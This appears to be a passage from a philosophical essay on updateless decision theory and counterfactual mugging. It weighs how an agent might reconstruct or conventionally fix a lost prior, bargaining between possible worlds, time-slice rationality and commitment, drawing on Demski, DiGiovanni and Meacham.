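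Kosoy regards the prior as subjective and doesn't expect a unique answer. In her comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she says that only a class of equivalent priors is privileged. Two priors μ and ν are equivalent if there is a constant C such that μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ. She suggests picking an intuitively appealing measure of complexity, such as the length of an expression in the lambda calculus (a very small programming language). She expects different reasonable choices to give similar results. Similarly, the theory in *Realism about the external world* (2026) predicts only what holds for every universal machine.

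Kosoy's class is too broad to determine whether the agent should pay in the mugging. The priors from machines A and B are equivalent with C = 64.5, yet the agent should pay under one and refuse under the other. When there are finitely many worlds, any two priors that give all of them positive probability are equivalent. An agent that learned its prior belonged to the class would therefore learn only that it had not considered heads impossible.

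If people designed a language before the toss and for other purposes, they can't have rigged it to favour tails. But the agent could still pick whichever such language lets it refuse, unless it decides to follow only the verdicts that are the same in all the common languages.

### Programs that nobody has found

After choosing a machine, the agent still has to work out which programs are shortest. Suppose the tails program consists of laws of physics and a starting state. If the laws involve chance, the program needs extra bits to record how each chance event turned out, and recording heads takes as many bits as recording tails. In Nesov's story, though, the coin is deterministic, so the laws and the starting state already imply tails. If another starting state with an equally short description leads to heads, the odds are still even. But the shortest heads program might use the same starting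 state and add an instruction to make this coin land differently. If that instruction takes 40 bits, the odds of heads are about one to a trillion and the agent should refuse.

Nobody knows which of these programs is shorter, and the shortest program of all may not divide neatly into laws, a starting state and exceptions, so claims about what the universal prior implies for a particular world are mostly guesses. The rule does give a clear answer for a logical coin. No program computes a world in which an odd digit of pi is even, so the agent should refuse, just as it should under a strict ur-prior.

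The agent can't replace the guesswork with calculation, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string. It can run more programs for longer and keep the shortest one it has found for each world. Finding a shorter program raises its estimate of that world's weight, but it generally can't tell whether an even shorter one exists. The agent therefore has only a lower bound on each weight, and lower bounds on two weights don't limit the ratio between them.

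| Time spent searching | Shortest tails program found | Shortest heads program found | Odds of heads to tails | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 50 bits | 50 bits | 1:1 | Pay |
| A month | 43 bits | 50 bits | 1:128 | Refuse |
| A year | 43 bits | 44 bits | 1:2 | Pay |

Hutter lists ordinary file compressors among the practical approximations. These compressors usually produce files with a whole number of bytes, so if a world's compressed description is one byte (eight bits) longer, its relative weight falls by a factor of 256.

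Neth also objects that two approximations may go on disagreeing however much data they share, because they may give probability zero to different sequences. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any prior a computer can calculate gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer can also produce. One can build such a sequence by always choosing whichever of the two possible next digits is less likely under the prior. The prior then never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so its probability for the whole sequence shrinks to zero. An agent that uses one approximation could therefore give no weight to a world that has non-negligible weight under another.

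### A prior from a known family

An agent that remembers something about the form of its prior may be able to recover the rest from its posterior. Suppose it knows that it used the universal prior of either machine A or machine B, but has forgotten which. If the coat's program is one bit shorter than the kitchen's on machine A, and the two are equally long on machine B, the agent can infer from a posterior ratio of 2 to 1 that it used A. It can then calculate the prior weight of every excluded world from the program lengths on A.

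The same method works for a family with infinitely many members. Suppose Nora has found her key and has to open a stiff lock. Let n be the number of tries she needs. If every try has the same chance of success, her prior is geometric:

P(n) = (1 − r) × r^(n−1),

where r is the chance that a try fails. She learns that n is at most 2, and her posterior is 2/3 for one try and 1/3 for two. In a geometric prior, P(2)/P(1) = r, so r must have been 1/2. Her prior was therefore 1/2 for one try and 1/4 for two, and the excluded worlds had a total weight of r² = 1/4. She can also work out how that quarter was divided: 1/8 for three tries, 1/16 for four, and so on.

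All of this depends on the assumption that her prior was geometric, since priors of other forms lead to the same posterior.

| What Nora believed about the lock | One try | Two tries | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every try has a 0.5 chance of success | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each failure loosens the lock, and the number of failures has a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
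| The chance per try is always the same, and is 0.2 (with probability 0.8) or 0.8 (with probability 0.2) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Suppose a policy loses $1 in the remaining worlds and gains $5 in the excluded ones. It is then right if the excluded worlds had a total weight above 1/6, so Nora should follow it if she held the beliefs in the top or bottom row, but not the middle one. The bottom row shows that she could easily go wrong even if she correctly remembers thinking that every try had the same chance of success. If she was unsure what that chance was, her prior was a mixture of geometric distributions, and the formula gives 0.25 instead of 0.52.

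She could have tested the assumption if her evidence had ruled out fewer worlds. Had she learned only that n was at most 3, her posterior would have contained two ratios, P(2)/P(1) and P(3)/P(2), which are equal in a geometric prior. In the middle row they are 0.5 and 0.25, and in the bottom row 0.5 and 0.68. But no such test can check the assumption for the excluded worlds, because a prior could be geometric up to n = 3 and have any shape beyond that.

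In some families, Nora can learn nothing about the missing number from the posterior. If she had spread her prior evenly over the numbers from 1 to N, then after learning that n is at most 2 she would give each remaining world probability one half, whether N was 3 or 3 million. Even in the geometric family, a small error in r causes larger relative errors at higher numbers of tries. If she takes r to be 0.49 instead of 0.5, her probability for three or more tries is nearly right, but her probability for exactly 101 tries is less than one seventh of the correct value.

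Statisticians face a similar problem when they can observe only part of a range. *A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities* (2021) proves that an algorithm can estimate a distribution over a whole region from samples in one part of it, if the distribution belongs to a specified class of smooth distributions. The algorithm fits a polynomial in the observed part and extends it to the rest. One term in the formula for the polynomial's degree is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest share of the region that the observed part may cover, so halving α quadruples that term. An agent with an exact posterior has no sampling error, but it still needs a reason to believe that its prior belonged to such a class.

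It could have such a reason if it knows how it formed its prior. Nora might remember that she treated the tries as independent, with the same chance of success each time, but not what that chance was. An artificial agent's designer might have documented the type of distribution but not its parameters. Either would be a record of the prior's form, which takes far less space than the prior itself. In counterfactual mugging, though, the agent would also need a record of the coin's chance of landing heads. Only the tails world remains, so the posterior contains no ratios from which the agent could work out that chance, even if it remembers that the chance was fixed.

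## Convention, and whether a reconstructed prior has any claim on the agent

As Demski points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, people who write about counterfactual mugging seldom run into this problem because they supply the missing chance themselves. They often say only that Omega tells the agent the coin landed tails, then construct a prior that gives each side 50 percent so they can apply the updateless formula. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this step because its description can serve as the agent's prior. Writers could remove the ambiguity by stating the prior as part of the problem, but nobody states a prior for an agent outside a thought experiment.

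Such an agent could set the lost weights by stipulation, as the writers do. It might adopt the rule that both sides of any coin get equal weight, without asking what it used to believe, much as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on without asking which is correct.

### What a convention must achieve

The rule has to give the same weights whichever way the coin fell. Suppose an agent instead gives a weight of 0.005 to whichever side it didn't see. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, this agent refuses after either result because it gives the other side a weight below 1/101. It gets nothing in either case, while always paying would have earned it $9,900 in both. No single set of weights could produce both refusals, because heads and tails can't both have a probability below 1/101.

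The convention also helps only if Omega's prediction depends on the procedure the agent actually uses. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega computes what the agent would do if asked. That computation would include the agent adopting the convention, even on the spot. But if Omega relied on a questionnaire the agent filled in years ago, paying now couldn't change what Omega would have done on heads. The agent would lose $100 on tails and gain nothing on heads, whatever the weights.

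The connection can be weak, though. Let d be the amount by which paying raises the probability that Omega would have handed over the $10,000 on heads. With equal weights on heads and tails, paying is worth 0.5 × d × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is positive if d is above 1 percent.

If the convention meets both conditions, it doesn't have to match the agent's old prior for the agent to pay. The agent will pay under any procedure that assigns heads a probability greater than 1/101.

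| Weight the convention gives heads | What the agent does | Expected gain if its old prior for heads was 0.5 | Expected gain if its old prior for heads was 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Pays | $4,950 | −$49.50 |
| 1/50 | Pays | $4,950 | −$49.50 |
| 1/129 | Refuses | $0 | $0 |

Omega responds only to whether the agent pays, so weights of 1/2 and 1/50 have the same results. Whether either convention makes money over many muggings depends on how often the coins land heads. Demski says he regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence in which heads comes up about half the time, with no pattern he could exploit. Such a sequence gives a reason to adopt a convention about coins, but no such sequence would support a convention about Lizard World.

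But choosing a convention is a decision, and an agent that has already seen tails is in a poor position to make it. By its present probabilities, any convention that assigns heads a probability above 1/101 costs $100, and any that assigns a lower one costs nothing. The agent can't compare conventions by its old prior instead, because it has lost that prior.

The agent also can't use its feeling that it ought to pay Omega as a reason to set the probability of heads at 1/2. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems intuitively right. The friend can't work out the odds, so he gives the winning outcomes a higher probability to make sense of his choice. An agent that picks its weights to justify paying Omega would be reasoning backward in the same way.

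A belief can bring good results without any evidence to support it. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) describes buying either a red or a spotted salamander. She likes you to be right, so she will buy whichever kind you believe she will buy, and will toss a coin if you are undecided. Planning to be certain of red guarantees you a true belief, while planning to stay at 50 percent doesn't. Yet certainty seems irrational, since nothing you know favours red. Horowitz concludes that we shouldn't judge a belief by what happens when someone adopts it. A convention for the mugging that is justified only by its winnings fails for the same reason if the agent means it as an opinion about the mugging's coin.

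### Bargaining between possible worlds

Everyone benefits from a convention about which side of the road to drive on, but in the mugging, a convention of equal weights benefits the heads world at the expense of the tails world. One might ask whether the two worlds would agree to it. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor with the idea that an updateless agent's hypotheses might bargain with one another.

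A standard method is Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. When the parties can divide the stakes freely, this outcome is also the best one under some fixed set of weights. Bargaining therefore yields a prior, but that prior depends on the stakes and may not assign 50–50 odds to a fair coin.

The earlier example of an agent with $500 and five visits from Omega uses this model. Demski maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds, and that product is highest when the agent pays twice.

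We can calculate the prior this bargain amounts to. If Omega accepted fractions of a payment, the product would be highest at about 2.5 payments, which leaves $25,250 in the heads world and $252.50 in the tails world. Nash bargaining implicitly weights each world in inverse proportion to its gain, here 1 to 100, so heads gets 1/101. At exactly that weight, an agent that maximises expected dollars is indifferent to paying. The weight is therefore compatible with the deal, but an agent that knew only the weight couldn't tell when to stop paying.

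The example also assumes that both worlds would have nothing if they failed to agree. But the tails world would still have its $500, so any payment leaves it worse off than no agreement would. Demski concedes that the world that benefits has nothing to offer the world that pays, so there is no motive for a bargain. He suggests imagining that the worlds agree to the occasional mugging as part of some larger deal.

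A larger bargain helps considerably, but not completely. Suppose Omega will toss 20 separate coins, on the usual terms for each. A policy of always paying leaves the agent at least $8,100 better off in every world with one or more heads. The agent loses only if all 20 coins land tails, which is one of 1,048,576 possible sequences. But in that world the agent has lost $2,000 and received nothing, so a bargain that needed the agent's consent in every world would still fail.

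Demski also poses the open problem of whether a fair bargain could justify mostly ignoring worlds like Lizard World. He calls such worlds greedy because the agent would have to arrange its behaviour everywhere else to suit them.

His later essay *Coherent Care* gives a different version of the bargaining idea, in which the agent groups worlds by what it might turn out to care about and rejects a policy only if another would be better for some group and worse for none. If all worlds belong to one group, the agent maximises expected utility under its prior and pays Omega. If heads and tails are in separate groups, it may refuse, because paying harms the tails group. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out. As it stands, an agent that has lost its weights would no longer need them to justify refusing, but it would need to know which worlds it cares about together.

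Meacham sketches a rule that assigns a strategy to every possible agent at once, choosing the assignment with the highest expected utility under an objective ur-prior. All agents would then judge the coin by the same weights, whatever each had once believed. They would still have to find out what the objective ur-prior is, and under Meacham's formula they average over the candidates.

### Why act on weights the agent doesn't hold?

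Even if an agent finds or agrees on a weight for heads, it still knows that the coin landed tails. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sees no reason for an agent to choose from an earlier point of view that it no longer occupies. The heads world may once have had equal weight, but it doesn't exist. He compares this with the view that an agent should commit to paying beforehand if it can, but shouldn't pay if it was "born into" the problem.

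He holds to this even when it guarantees a loss in the actual world. In a version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With suitable stakes, the results are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
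|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on waking | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, Beauty gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth $1.50. When she wakes, she gives tails 2/3 under one well-known rule, because tails involves twice as many awakenings. She also knows that she will choose the same way each time, so she values the second bet at (1/3) × −$19 + (2/3) × $12, or about $1.67. She takes both bets and loses $2 however the coin lands.

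DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, the second bet is still a good one given what she believes when she wakes, and she shouldn't refuse it just because it completes a losing pair.

DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that you now and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers, as two people are, and that each should do what is best given its own evidence. Suppose a driver in the desert will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him in town. Some people think it is obvious that you should pay once you are there. DiGiovanni compares this to the driver demanding that your mother, who values your life as much as you do, burn $5. He sees no reason for her to do it, since nothing bad will happen if she refuses.

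This rests on what the philosopher Sarah Moss calls time-slice epistemology, the position that what is rational for you at a given time depends only on your mental states at that time. Brian Hedden defends a similar view in *Time-slice rationality* (2015), where he proposes to replace conditioning with a rule about what to believe given your current evidence. Under his proposal, you could still use a reconstructed prior to work out what the evidence supports. DiGiovanni objects to using such a prior in place of your present beliefs when choosing.

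The time-slice view alone doesn't rule out paying Omega. Meacham points out that the second version of his cohesive decision theory, which averages over the initial credences the agent may have had, uses only the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. An agent can therefore pay Omega based on its present state, which includes an opinion about its past. To conclude that it should refuse, one has to add that it should maximise expected utility using its present probabilities for the worlds.

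Meacham reports that several people have asked him why anyone should do what seems reasonable by their initial credences. He answers that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the question assumes that his own theory, cohesive decision theory, is wrong. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory is being reasonable by its current credences. He adds that the agent doesn't ignore what it has learned, because its strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

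DiGiovanni makes the same charge against those who argue that an updateless policy makes the most money. He answers that it does so only under a prior that the agent has given up, so their argument assumes that the prior should count. Both charges seem fair. Whether paying is better depends on which probabilities should count, and neither side can settle that by calculating expected utility.

Meacham therefore appeals to cases. He says we have reason to accept his theory to the extent that it prescribes what seems intuitively right. *How to not do decision theory backwards* rejects this method on the grounds that a feeling that one should do something is only a claim to have reasons for it. The cases don't all favour Meacham's theory either. In one, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so his theory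 prescribes going, which he accepts is counterintuitive.

DiGiovanni finds it compelling that one should maximise expected value according to one's updated beliefs, and he bases his view on that principle. But others find it just as compelling that one should follow the best policy, and he grants that he can't call them wrong.

*Coherent Care* tries to give a reason that doesn't depend on intuitions about the mugging. Demski thinks that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's parts and behaviours serve common purposes. Good advice shouldn't set these decisions against one another, which can happen when each time slice is advised separately. This counts against DiGiovanni's comparison with two people, but it doesn't establish that the agent must pay, since Demski allows that the decisions' shared purpose may be to get what the agent wants only in the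 real world.

### Which prior would have a claim

Someone who accepts updateless choice may still doubt that a reconstructed prior should guide it. Whether it should depends on why they accept updateless choice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the updateless verdicts as something like "cooperating with your past self". If that is the reason to pay, the past self's actual credence should determine the choice, and a convention the past self never held would have no authority, however sensible. In Nesov's story, the agent had never heard of Omega before the toss, so it is also unclear what it would be cooperating with.

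The design approach in *Coherent Care* favours a different prior. Demski treats a decision problem as a test that measures how well a decision procedure does on average, using the problem's own probabilities. If the coin is fair, a convention of 1/2 will do well, while an agent that faithfully recovers an old credence of 0.005 will do badly. Demski notes that the agent doesn't learn these probabilities from the test. The procedure has to supply its own prior, which he calls "a real cost" of updateless decision theory.

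The agent can't choose that prior by accuracy, because once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate weight for heads is zero. The same problem arises with a logical coin, so Demski's call for a standard beyond accuracy applies to ordinary coins too. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he imagines a critic who replies that a prior is subjective and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own. The critic cites Ben Levinstein's result that an agent tends to rate its own beliefs as the best when it judges beliefs by how well they would guide its later decisions. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. For example, Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing exactly what they are.

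Demski then asks what prior people should give a superintelligent AI that already has the right goals. The critic suggests the human prior. But suppose people have narrowed that prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the AI could find out. If the AI chose updatelessly, giving the two even odds, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The critic agrees that the AI should learn which prior is correct and act on it. Demski replies that people are in the same position, since they too are still working out which prior to use.

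In the mugging, this means that an agent unsure whether the right weight for heads is 1/2 or 0 should keep investigating, and may change its mind about paying if it discovers that Omega used a coin with two tails. It should still disregard the news that the coin landed tails. Demski doesn't give a general way to separate evidence about the correct prior from evidence about the world. He claims only that "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'" and that some such distinction exists.

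### Committing from now on

An agent can avoid these questions for future choices. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni says that an agent with reason to become updateless should do so with respect to the prior it has at that moment. The agent already has those probabilities, so it doesn't have to recover them.

Suppose an agent has seen Omega's first coin land tails and is deciding whether to pay. Omega will toss a second coin tomorrow on the same terms. The agent now gives heads a probability of 0 on the first coin and 0.5 on the second.

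| Policy | First coin | Second coin | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | −$100 | +$4,950 | $4,850 |
| Pay only on the second | $0 | +$4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on the first | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is to refuse on the first coin and pay on the second. If the second coin also lands tails, the agent will pay for the sake of a heads world it has ruled out, just as an agent that had always been updateless would. To do this, it has to save today's probabilities or work out its policy now, because tomorrow it will condition on the result. Starting later also has an advantage, because an agent that already knows it is on Earth gives Lizard World no weight, so the lizards' rewards give it no reason to refuse.

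The agent must also be able to bind itself. DiGiovanni warns that an intention is weaker than a commitment, since the agent can decide otherwise tomorrow. People do get themselves to the gym, but there, having set out makes it easier to carry on. He doubts that he could make himself leave money in an open box in front of him. If the agent would go back on its plan, Omega will predict this, and the agent will get nothing on heads. A contract like Nesov's, with a $1,000 penalty for refusing, would solve this problem for tomorrow's coin.

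The case is harder if the coin has landed but the agent hasn't seen the result. The agent's probability for heads is still 0.5, so commitment looks worth $4,950, but Omega may already have made its prediction. Meacham discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor decides before the agent is born. An agent that considers only what its acts cause gains nothing by binding itself, because it can't affect the prediction. An agent that treats its acts as evidence will bind itself, because doing so suggests that the predictor foresaw it. Commitment is therefore too late for the first agent once Omega has made its prediction, and too late for the second once it has learned how the coin landed.

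It is also uncertain whether an agent that has become updateless would want to stay that way. Demski wrote in a 2024 essay that he knew of no theorem showing that it would, and he and colleagues have since sketched basic results for several versions of the theory. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who programs a machine to act in a certain way is probably deciding as other people would, while the machine, making the same choice a thousand years later, might decide as other machines would. The two decisions could therefore be evidence of different things. Demski replied that his kind of result has to exclude this possibility by assuming that the environment responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrived at it.

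None of this covers the coin that the agent has already seen. Another commenter, responding to DiGiovanni, suggested a way to extend the commitment backward. Someone who resolves today to be updateless would have done so at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and since only an accident prevented it, they could act as if they had. DiGiovanni answers that he sees no mistake to correct from his present perspective. A third commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that much power over them. An agent that accepts the argument has to find out what weight heads had before the toss, while one that rejects it keeps its $100 this time and pays after the next toss that lands tails.
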